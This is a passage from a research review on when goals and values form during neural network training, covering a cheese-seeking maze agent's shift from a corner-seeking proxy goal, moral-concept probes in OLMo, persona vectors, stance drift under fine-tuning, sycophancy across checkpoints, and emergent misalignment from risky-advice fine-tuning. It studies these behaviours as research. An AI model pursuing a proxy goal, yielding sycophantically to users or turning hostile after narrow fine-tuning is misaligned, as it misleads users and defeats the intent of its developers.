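The transformers in the stage studies learned to predict text or numbers. They received no reward, and nobody tested them for goals or stances. An induction head completes a repeated insult as readily as a repeated compliment, so the time at which it formed is not evidence of when a preference for kindness would form.

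The models' behavior also didn't affect their training data, so these studies couldn't test shard theory's claim that an agent's habits shape what it experiences next.

The parts of the induction circuit began to work together long before they affected the model's behaviour. If the same is true of a value, researchers who rely on behavioural tests will date its origin too late. Components can also change roles, so researchers who traced the maze-solving mouse's 11 cheese channels back through training couldn't assume that those channels had always tracked cheese. They would also have to look for cheese-tracking elsewhere in the network.

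## Does an agent trained by reward acquire its goal in stages?

The best-documented example of an agent's goals changing during training is a simulated mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained to find cheese on a small grid. In 23 of 25 runs with the settings they studied most closely, the mouse went through three distinct policies, and its estimated complexity rose sharply at each change. To predict this, they first had to extend singular learning theory, which covered learning from data, to learning from reward.

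### Replacing loss with regret

An ordinary Bayesian learner judges each weight setting by how well it predicts the data, but a reward isn't a prediction. Elliott and colleagues borrowed a principle from control theory that treats a costly outcome as an improbable one, with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The cost of an episode is how far its return fell short of the best expected return from the same starting position. A policy's average shortfall is its regret, $G$. After $n$ episodes, the learner gives each weight setting $w$ a probability proportional to

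$$\text{prior}(w) \times e^{-nG_n(w)},$$

where $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret from the episodes so far.

The estimate needs a correction, because the mouse collected those episodes while following earlier policies. Suppose the mouse once wandered around and found nothing, and a candidate policy is a tenth as likely as the earlier policy to make the same moves. That episode then counts a tenth as much against the candidate.

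With these definitions, the free energy formula holds with regret in place of loss: $F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$.

The theorem's main assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a slot machine that pays 1 on half of its plays, because the best expected return is 0.5 and a win returns 1. Most real tasks involve some luck, so this is a serious restriction. For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem also needs a condition on how noisy the regret estimates are, which researchers have to check case by case. The theorem's application to the mouse's final policy is therefore more secure than its application to the two before it.

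The link between this idealised learner and gradient descent is still unproved, so Elliott and colleagues use the theory only to make predictions. Since REINFORCE can produce plateaus and sudden drops in regret by itself, their most informative prediction is that the LLC should rise at each drop.

### Three policies on the way to the cheese

The grid has 11 by 11 cells and no inner walls. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step after the first. In a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the mouse and the cheese both start in random cells. In the others, the cheese is in the top-left corner and only the mouse's position is random. The network processes the grid as an image through 15 convolutional layers. It learns by plain REINFORCE over about 8,000 updates.

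There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly and examine what the mouse would do in each. They could therefore easily distinguish a mouse that seeks the corner from one that seeks the cheese.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
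| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when possible | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese from anywhere | 329 (85) |

If 60% of episodes have random positions, the corner policy reaches the cheese by a shortest path in a little over 57% of all episodes. It always succeeds when the cheese is in the corner, and it succeeds in 29% of the random arrangements because the cheese happens to lie in the right direction. In the other random arrangements, the mouse ends up in the corner and earns nothing.

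The researchers tried 12 settings, with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.7 and $\gamma$ between 0.97 and 0.99, and trained 14 or 15 networks from different seeds in each. The LLCs in the table come from the 25 runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. They chose this setting because it had the largest proportion of runs with both transitions, so we can't use it to infer how common such stages are in general.

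The rise in the LLC is good evidence that the later policies are more complex. The overall size of the weights grew without steps, and the LLC was not simply a linear function of regret. But we can't tell from the order of the policies whether complexity determined it, because moving up and left is both simple and what the training episodes reward most often. When all positions are random, the mouse doesn't go through policies that favour the top-left corner.

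A follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), estimated the LLC of each part of the network separately. In phase 1, nearly all the complexity was in the last two layers, as you would expect of a policy that ignores the grid. At the start of phase 2, the LLC of the convolutional layers rose sharply, and it stayed dominant from then on. The first transition therefore brought a new part of the network into use, which is stronger evidence of a stage than a sudden drop in regret. However, saddle-to-saddle learning could produce the same pattern.

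In a few runs, the mouse went through an extra phase before it fully learned to seek the cheese. During this phase, it behaved perfectly only when it started on one side of the cheese (for example, level with it or to its right). This looks more like a skill spreading from some situations to others than a single switch between goals.

### Why some runs skip the corner policy

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse didn't adopt the corner policy in any run. It went directly from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, it skipped the corner policy in only some runs.

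The free energy formula offers an explanation. The idealised learner favours the corner policy at some point only if that policy overtakes the first one before the cheese policy does. With the LLCs in the table, this requires

$$\frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_2 - G_3} > \frac{126 - 28}{329 - 126} \approx 0.48,$$

where $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are the regrets of the three policies. Part of the corner policy's advantage over the first policy is that it wastes fewer steps. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, wasted steps cost little, so the numerator shrinks. The corner policy's remaining regret comes entirely from episodes with random positions, so a higher $\alpha$ increases the denominator, and by a larger factor than the numerator. Both changes make skipping more likely, which is what happened. This checks only the direction of the effect, because the LLCs come from a single setting.

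Reinforcement can explain the skipping too. If a shorter path earns hardly any extra reward, REINFORCE strengthens the direct route to the corner slowly, so cheese-seeking may develop first.

The timing of the corner policy fits the Bayesian account less well. Elliott and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts the number of updates before it appears to within about 9%:

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

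For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, this gives about 990 updates. Both accounts can explain why the wait gets longer as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But it also gets longer as $\alpha$ rises, even though the researchers argue that a higher $\alpha$ gives the mouse more reason to abandon its first policy. A larger gain in regret should make the Bayesian switch happen earlier, unless the difference in complexity also grows.

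In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues tested what triggers the move to cheese-seeking. They removed about 20 of the 14,520 starting positions from training. In these, the cheese is next to the corner along one wall, and the mouse is against the corner's other wall. For instance, the cheese is one cell to the right of the corner, and the mouse is somewhere down the left-hand wall. Without these starts, the share of runs that had reached phase 3 by checkpoint 5,000 fell from 35% to 18%, and the share at the end of training fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image starts near the opposite corner made no significant difference.

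Reinforcement is a plausible explanation. A mouse that only moves up and left gets stuck in the corner beside the cheese, where one stray step to the right earns a reward. These starts are probably where the mouse is most likely to be rewarded for leaving its usual route. Removing so few of them hardly changes a policy's average regret, so the free energy formula doesn't obviously explain such a large effect. This is some of the best evidence in either study that an agent's particular experiences matter, as shard theory predicts.

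### Refinement or replacement?

Elliott and colleagues contrast two views of how policies develop. In the "standard view", which they call implicit and underdeveloped, later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and an agent fails to reach the optimal policy because of poor optimisation or a lack of compute. In their "SLT-informed view", based on singular learning theory, a transition can change the underlying algorithm, and a worse policy may persist because it is simpler and the agent has not yet seen enough data. In their example run, they rewarded a mouse only for reaching cheese, but stopping at update 2,000 would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

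They speculate that something similar could happen in an agent trained in many different environments. A general habit of gathering resources might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, so training might favor the habit even if it earned less reward. They have no experimental evidence for this yet.

In shard theory, as in the standard view, later values build on earlier ones, but shard theory doesn't assume that enough training leads to the optimal policy. The mouse's behaviour fits shard theory quite well. We can read its corner policy as two heuristics: it heads for the corner, and it goes straight to the cheese when the cheese is directly above it or directly to its left. The first heuristic is a tidier version of the phase 1 policy. In phase 3, the mouse still goes up and left when the cheese is in that direction, but it has also learned to go down and right. Each policy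 keeps what worked in the previous one, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the network kept its old mechanisms or rebuilt them.

The original study also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2 and 3 are equally good. The estimate often still spiked or changed slope at the transition between those phases. This suggests that the network partly rebuilt its way of handling the corner as the mouse learned to find cheese elsewhere, although these estimates were much noisier than the main ones.

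### Does the corner habit survive?

In the follow-up, Elliott and colleagues looked for traces of the corner policy inside the network. They measured how each layer's complexity would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common in training, which they call a susceptibility. If two groups of starting positions have very different susceptibilities, the network may process them with different mechanisms.

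At the beginning of phase 3, the starts formed two clusters. One contained the starts that the corner policy already handled well, with the mouse below the cheese, to its right, or both. Making these more common would have simplified the network or added little complexity. The other cluster contained the remaining starts, and making those more common would have made the network more complex. The researchers suggested that the network had kept a simple routine from phase 2 and added a more complicated one for the new cases, which is almost exactly what shard theory would predict.

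The two clusters then gradually merged while the policy stayed nearly the same. They merged during the slow fall in the LLC that the original study had found in every run. In ten runs with $\alpha = 0.6$, the LLC and the distance between the clusters declined together, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. If the network did have two routines, it seems to have combined them long after the mouse had mastered the task.

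To test whether the clusters were left over from the corner policy of phase 2, the researchers compared 79 runs that went through that phase with 25 that skipped it, all with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The two groups had clearly different susceptibilities at the end of training. But the runs that skipped phase 2 also tended to reach phase 3 earlier, so their clusters had more time to merge. When the researchers compared the runs 6,000 updates after each entered phase 3, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

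They also steered the mouse, much as Mini and colleagues had done. They recorded how the activations changed when they moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, then added a growing multiple of this change until the mouse's preferred move no longer led to the cheese. They needed a larger multiple to turn the mouse away from cheese above it or to its left than from cheese below it or to its right. This asymmetry lasted to the end of training, but it doesn't show that the corner habit survived, because it was larger in the runs that had skipped the corner policy (0.30, compared with 0.18).

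The asymmetry may arise because the cheese was in the top-left corner in half of the episodes, so every mouse got extra practice at moving up and left. That would explain why both groups favour these directions, but not why the effect is stronger in the runs that skipped phase 2.

Such asymmetries can also arise without a corner policy. When all positions were random, 79% of 101 runs still treated one or two directions as simpler than the others early on, and the network's initial weights mostly determined which ones. When the researchers placed the mouse directly to the right of the cheese in an extra 30% of episodes, that direction became the only favoured one in 77 of 100 runs, compared with around 15% normally. The mix of training episodes can therefore shape how a network carries out a policy, even when the policy is optimal everywhere.

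These results count somewhat against the corner habit surviving, since neither test found a lasting trace that depended on going through phase 2. But they don't rule out an inherited routine that existed and then quickly disappeared. The steering effect also persisted after the clusters had merged, so susceptibilities must miss part of the network's structure. A more direct test would be to remove the cheese from the grid and see whether the final mouse heads for the corner.

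### How many episodes does it take to learn the right goal?

A mouse that seeks the corner after training on a reward for cheese is an example of goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy, a goal that was correlated with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how goal misgeneralisation depends on the share of "distinguishing" episodes, in which pursuing the proxy perfectly can mean doing badly at the intended goal. For the mouse, these are mostly episodes with the cheese away from the corner.

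Their first theorem shows why rare episodes are a problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training episodes are distinguishing. A policy that pursues only the proxy does perfectly in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the training method tends to find.

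Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in walled mazes with PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm than REINFORCE, and varied the share of distinguishing episodes from 0.001% to 10%. With an ordinary fixed mix of episodes, the mouse kept misgeneralising until that share reached around 10%. In another game, where the proxy for the cheese was a dish, about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the agent slightly more robust. Almost any account of learning, not just singular learning theory, would predict that more data helps.

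Between these extremes, the mouse learned to reach the cheese in more and more positions as the share of distinguishing episodes rose. It didn't switch from the corner to the cheese everywhere, so its goal seems to have been partly tied to context, as shard theory would predict. But this comparison used one trained network per setting, and only at the end of training, so the gradual change across training mixes doesn't tell us how quickly the goal changes within a single run.

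As a remedy, the study proposes minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst case. An adversary picking episodes to make the mouse do badly would keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to follow it. The second theorem shows that a policy within some margin of the minimax optimum is also within that margin of the best return after deployment, however rare distinguishing episodes were in the original mix.

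Practical versions of this method estimate the regret of each maze and train more on those where it is high. With 1% distinguishing episodes, all the versions tested learned to seek the cheese, while ordinary training still produced a corner-seeker. But these methods can't help if distinguishing mazes never turn up and the algorithm can't create them. They also depend on good estimates of the best possible return. In a third game, with keys and chests, one version's estimates were so poor that it did worse than ordinary training.

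Both accounts can explain why this works. In the Bayesian account, extra episodes that distinguish the two policies widen the gap in regret between them, so the better one should overtake the other sooner. In the shard theory account, these episodes give the mouse more rewards that only cheese-seeking can earn.

The mouse experiments have other limits. Elliott and colleagues used a tiny, deterministic world and trained only with plain REINFORCE. That algorithm is especially prone to long plateaus, so we don't know whether others would produce the same phases. The mouse also had only one source of reward, and only a cheese-seeking policy could bring its regret to zero. An agent with several sources of reward might have kept more than one goal.

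## When do language models come to represent and express values?

Elliott and colleagues could calculate what their mouse would do from every possible starting position. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers either test which concepts they can read from its activations or study the answers it gives. They can read moral concepts from the activations very early in pretraining, before the model has received any reward. The stances a model expresses can shift much later, usually when developers change what they train it on.

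### Moral words come before moral meaning

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the institute that made Olmo 3, at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 updates apart over the first 36,000 updates of pretraining. The probes had to separate pairs such as "betrayed" and "greeted", as well as three other kinds of sentence pair. The table shows when each probe's accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, first reached 70%.

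| Distinction | Example | Update at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy at update 36,000 | Accuracy from vocabulary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | betrayed / greeted | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative word | excellent food / terrible food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on combining words | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
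| Correct or incorrect syntax | the finished report / finished the report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The date for combined moral meaning is an average of results ranging from 4,000 to 7,000, depending on which examples went into the test set. All the checkpoints come from a single training run, so we don't know how much the dates would vary between runs.

The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains. The higher this accuracy, the earlier the probe succeeds, without exception. The dates may therefore reflect the test sentences more than how the model acquires moral concepts, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

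The evidence that the model combines words comes from a different test. The pairs for combined meaning fall into four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. A probe trained on three types then classified the fourth, which shares almost none of their deciding words. On the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the classifier that sees only vocabulary. The probe's accuracy passed 70% by update 3,000.

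The 70% threshold also exaggerates the gap between moral words and combined meaning. A probe that levels off at 96% is less than half of the way from chance to its final accuracy when it reaches 70%, while one that levels off at 77% is about three quarters of the way. Two probes that rose in the same proportion would therefore cross the threshold at different times.

Reblitz-Richardson describes moral words and sentiment as emerging sharply, and combined meaning and syntax as emerging gradually. The paper suggests that a network can learn a distinction suddenly when individual words reveal it, but needs longer when it has to relate several words to each other. It doesn't claim that the sharp changes were truly discontinuous, since nothing is known about what happened between checkpoints.

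Even this cautious division looks too neat. In a repeat measurement with the same kind of probe, accuracy on moral words rose from 59% before training to 73% at update 1,000 and 94% at update 4,000, so most of the rise came after update 1,000. On the test with unfamiliar sentence types, accuracy rose from 55% to 67% by update 2,000, 78% by update 5,000 and about 82% by update 9,000. Both kinds of moral distinction took thousands of updates to learn, and combined meaning took perhaps twice as long. But everything in the table happened within the first 0.6% of the finished model's training on 2.2 trillion tokens.

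Singular learning theory would lead us to expect a network to learn simple distinctions before complex ones. But nobody measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) in these checkpoints, and ordinary gradient descent would probably produce the same order anyway, because the network gets more frequent and more direct evidence of distinctions that single words reveal. The results provide even less evidence for or against shard theory, because next-token prediction doesn't reward the model for acting on a moral distinction.

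In a small further experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether moral text strengthens moral concepts. Starting from the checkpoint at update 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. The repetitive statements made the distinction easier to disrupt with noise, but the difference was only just significant after a correction for the size of the activations.

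### An early layout and a false jump

A model that can tell moral sentences from neutral ones might have a single moral detector, or it might represent cruelty, cheating and betrayal separately. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, on the same 37 checkpoints. Each probe gives a weight to every number in the activations, and these weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

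| Update | Average cosine between the six directions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The directions quickly came to share a common component and then slowly drifted apart. By update 2,000 their arrangement was close to final, although the probes' accuracy would still rise by about ten percentage points. In the finished model, six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the moral ones, so the common component isn't something that any six probes would share. The study didn't control for emotional charge, so the component may reflect that instead of morality.

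In an earlier version of the analysis, the average cosine switched between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at every 5,000th update. These jumps came from the probes, though somebody looking for stages could easily have mistaken them for transitions in the model. Like the model, a probe starts from random weights, and the first analysis ran in batches without fixing the random seed. When Reblitz-Richardson fixed the seed, the jumps disappeared and the smooth curve remained.

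The remaining pattern is a fast early change followed by slow refinement. The fast change covers only two or three checkpoints, too few to show whether it is a single transition, several small ones or a steep but steady climb. The slow refinement fits the gradual account better, though singular learning theory also allows refinement between transitions.

### What post-training does to moral concepts

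*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found five kinds of moral content in base models and compared each model with its instruction-tuned version. The effects of post-training differed by model family. It made care stand out more in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity stand out more in Mistral-7B, made all five kinds less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B, and had little effect on Llama-3.1-70B. These comparisons can't show how fast the changes happened because they include only two versions of each model.

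A concept can be readable from a model's activations without influencing the model's behavior. To test for such influence, researchers added the direction representing each moral concept to the activations while a model answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concept, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the amount added, so the concept is connected to what the model writes about morality. In the Qwen models, post-training made the answers two to four times less sensitive to this intervention, while in Llama-3.1-8B it made them more than three times as sensitive.

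This goes further than a probe, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the experiments on the mouse's cheese channels, which could have represented a belief instead of a goal. A model pushed towards "care" might rate kindness as more important because it now favours kindness, or because it is now writing as somebody who does.

### Learning to play a character

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility directly. They looked for directions in the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 that correspond to four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humor.

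A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They described Alex as meaning to cause harm in one version and as harmless in the other. They averaged the model's activations over its answers to each version and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for "evil". Then they added this direction to the activations while the model answered neutral questions, and another language model scored how evil the answers were.

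The method first worked after about 0.22% of pretraining, but the timing varied by trait. The direction for evil had nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing, most of all early on. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, and this similarity rose steadily.

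The method works only with a model that can write coherent answers, and the researchers discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. A direction could have existed before they could detect it, which they say makes their estimate conservative. A trait's apparent arrival may also partly reflect when the model learned to write well enough for the test.

Directions from these early checkpoints still worked on the fully post-trained chat model. Post-training evidently reused structure from pretraining instead of building its own, much as shard theory expects later values to build on earlier ones. At 0.22% of pretraining, the model had learned how evil characters talk, but we can't conclude that it had evil values and hid them later. Post-training has much more influence on whether the model tends to act like an evil character.

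Timing within pretraining can matter too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models given synthetic text about aligned or misaligned AI at different times. Adding the text near the end changed the base models more than spreading it throughout pretraining. After post-training, the effect of timing was less clear. Misalignment was 13.2% in models that had seen extra text about aligned AI throughout, and 15.2% in models that had seen it only in the final 1% of base training.

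Timing therefore affected the base models, though it wouldn't affect an idealised Bayesian learner. This is only weak evidence for shard theory, because networks tend to reflect recent data more strongly than old data, and any lasting advantage of early exposure was only two percentage points.

### Fine-tuning copies the stances in its data

To find out when models begin to express particular stances, Bhatia and colleagues put their 550 questions on 11 topics to four base models during post-training. They fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion, each on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers.

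They summarised the changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the share of the phase that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.5 means the probability took half the phase to get close to its extreme.

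The 0.38 rise in neutral answers about immigration, described earlier, came from training the smaller Llama model on WildChat and had a drift time of 0.09. The batch size and the amount of data imply about 6,000 updates, and there was a checkpoint every 500, so that drift time means only that the change was already present at the first checkpoint after the start.

In the same model, Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. This matches the stances in the training data. Among examples related to their questions, Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of those from WildChat as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive. Most of the neutral examples they checked more closely were refusals, which WildChat had inherited from GPT-3.5. So a model can become "neutral on immigration" by copying an older chatbot's habit of declining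 to answer.

We can see why imitation would produce an early, rapid change by adapting the earlier example of the mouse at a fork. Suppose a single weight controls the probability $p$ of a neutral answer, and a share $q$ of the training examples are neutral. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then changes $p$ at the average rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p)(q-p).$$

If $p$ starts at 0.3 and $q$ is 0.72, $p$ rises fastest at first, slows as it approaches 0.72, and stops there. The plot would show a rapid shift followed by a long stable period, even though only one weight had changed. In the actual runs, the learning rate also peaked 3% of the way in and then declined, which would concentrate the change even more near the start.

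The equation also shows how imitation differs from reward. If neutral answers earned a reward of 1 and others earned nothing, REINFORCE would keep pushing $p$ towards 1, whereas imitation stops changing $p$ once the model matches its data. Under SFT, the model can learn from answers it didn't produce, so its own habits don't determine its training examples. This removes the feedback loop that leads shard theorists to expect early habits to shape later values. The rapid shift is therefore weak evidence about shard theory. It is also weak evidence for stages, because it began exactly when the data and the objective changed.

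Models' political stances also correlate with those in their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the two for Olmo models and found a correlation of 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after preference optimisation. But all the training datasets, from pretraining onwards, leaned in the same direction on each issue and differed mainly in how strongly, so we can't infer from the correlations which training phase gave the models their stances.

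### Why preference training often changes little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues used three methods to train the models on two standard sets of preference pairs. PPO, which needs a separate reward model, includes a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the fine-tuned model as a reference. SimPO uses no reference model and trains the model to make the better answer more likely than the worse one by a fixed margin.

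The researchers conclude that this training caused minimal or no drift. That is a little too strong, because in their own results on one of the standard datasets, support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Most of the other changes they list were smaller, and the stances from SFT generally persisted.

They suspected the data was the reason. In most of the standard pairs, the better and worse answers took nearly the same stance and differed in things like tone, length and style. A method that learns from the difference between two answers can't learn a stance from a pair in which both answers share it.

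To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
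|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

When the data contained a clear contrast, DPO could largely replace a stance that SFT had established. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends to take and only partly instils unfamiliar ones. This may be true for immigration, but it doesn't fit the results for abortion. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or below, and it became the dominant stance.

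The researchers attribute the differences between methods to the methods' objectives. They have some direct evidence for this with PPO, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But they also used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times as high as for the other two methods, so some of DPO's advantage may come from larger steps.

The changes under DPO were also slower than those under SFT. On immigration and abortion, the preferred stance took about 400 to 500 of the run's roughly 890 updates to get close to its peak. Slower change isn't necessarily more gradual, because drift time records only when a stance gets close to its peak. A stance that climbed steadily for 450 updates and one that stayed flat for 400 and then jumped would have similar drift times.

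Shard theory explains the general pattern well. Training strengthens whatever distinguishes the favoured behaviour from the alternative, so if both express the same stance, there is no difference in stance to strengthen. But almost any theory of learning would predict the same. Shard theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that traces of the old stance survive inside the model after DPO has replaced it. Bhatia and colleagues couldn't test this because they measured only the model's answers.

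Differences between the paired responses in the preference data may also explain why preference optimisation had a larger effect in other studies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how strongly their trait directions could influence Olmo 3 after each phase of post-training. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell with DPO, which they link to preference data that discourages harmful content. If so, DPO suppressed harmful traits because the paired responses differed in harmfulness, and it didn't change political stances in the other study because the pairs there expressed similar ones.

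### Which questions a model gives way on

A stable average can hide a lot of change. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, each running from a base model to a released one. They showed each checkpoint a short moral account, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

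The main measure of giving way is how much more often the model abandons the planted verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. This control matters because the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, at the end of its main pretraining phase, abandoned the verdict 46% of the time without any pressure.

In that model, giving way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 updates, one of the sharpest changes in any value-related measurement of a language model. The rise came just after the developers added instructions and answers to the training data, during the second phase of pretraining. In another family, Apertus, the measure stayed low until SFT and then went from 0.10 to 0.27. A third, K2-Horizon, gave way from its first available checkpoint and showed no trend afterwards. The onset of sycophancy seems to depend on when a model is trained on a certain kind of data, because the timing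 should be more consistent if sycophancy were a stage that every network reaches at a certain point in its development.

Huang and Cai also recorded which of 240 moral accounts each checkpoint gave way on most. This pattern hardly ever settled during pretraining. Neighbouring checkpoints usually shared few weaknesses beyond the verdicts they would have dropped anyway. The general tendency to give way may already be a lasting influence at this point, and so a value in the sense used in this report, but the particular weaknesses don't last, so they aren't values.

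The models' patterns of giving way under pressure became stable during post-training. To measure this, researchers predicted the released model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then checked how much of the remaining error they could remove by adding that checkpoint's own pattern of giving way. For the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3, adding the SFT checkpoint's pattern removed 53% of the error, and adding the DPO checkpoint's removed 92%. For the version trained to reason at length, the SFT checkpoint's pattern already removed 89%, so DPO could add little. Because DPO comes after SFT, its checkpoint would probably resemble the released model more closely even if nothing special happened during DPO.

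Comparing models with a common base is more informative. For Tülu-3 8B, the DPO checkpoint from its own training removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model post-trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Models with the same pretraining can therefore end up with different weaknesses. This is compatible with shard theory's emphasis on training history, but it doesn't test whether the order of training matters, because the models also saw different data.

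Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept more of the base model's pattern. In five such versions of Olmo 3, the base removed between 33% and 94% of the error, compared with at most 15% in the main comparisons of models that had gone through SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning may preserve existing habits because it trains the model on its own behaviour, as shard theorists would expect. Or the training tasks may have had little to do with moral verdicts.

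Bhatia and colleagues tracked averages, which could hide similar changes. Repeating their analysis for each question, with more frequent checkpoints, would show whether stances moved in opposite directions.

### Narrow fine-tuning and the search for a switch

A model that learns to give bad advice on one subject sometimes starts giving harmful answers on others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it seems like a good candidate for a sudden change in values. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models go through a sharp transition, with a matching change inside the network.

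Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model. They froze its original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on risky advice again. Other runs started with safe advice. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, collected 50 answers to each, and had another language model judge whether the answers were misaligned.

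Misalignment did appear, and it rose quickly. In the original training data, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With that data, misalignment seemed to vanish after only 40 examples of safe advice, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. This could have suggested that the model had switched to a new and more stable set of values. But when Rao and colleagues made the answer lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

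They looked for an internal transition by tracking the direction in which the adapter's weights were moving. At each point, they calculated the cosine between two displacements, from the current weights to those five updates earlier and to those five updates later. A cosine of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have turned back. The cosine spiked around update 200 in the first round of training, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. Later rounds had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. No internal transition reliably predicted the change in behaviour.

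This counts against the claim that emergent misalignment has a clear internal signature, but the study covers one model and mainly tracks how a few added weights move. The network could change how it uses its existing structure without any sharp turn in those weights. Rao and colleagues cite Miles Wang and colleagues, who found that internal features for misaligned characters control emergent misalignment, and that a "toxic persona" feature predicts it best. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a direction for evil characters exists from early in pretraining. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore produce emergent misalignment just by strengthening a representation the model already has.

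If that is right, behaviour could change quickly and across many subjects without any new mechanism forming. This would still be reinforcement in a broad sense, but it would fit poorly with shard theory, in which values are tied to the contexts where they formed. A model fine-tuned only on financial advice shouldn't become hostile when asked about something else, unless the training has strengthened a tendency that those contexts already shared.

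## How does cheating for reward take hold while a language model is trained?

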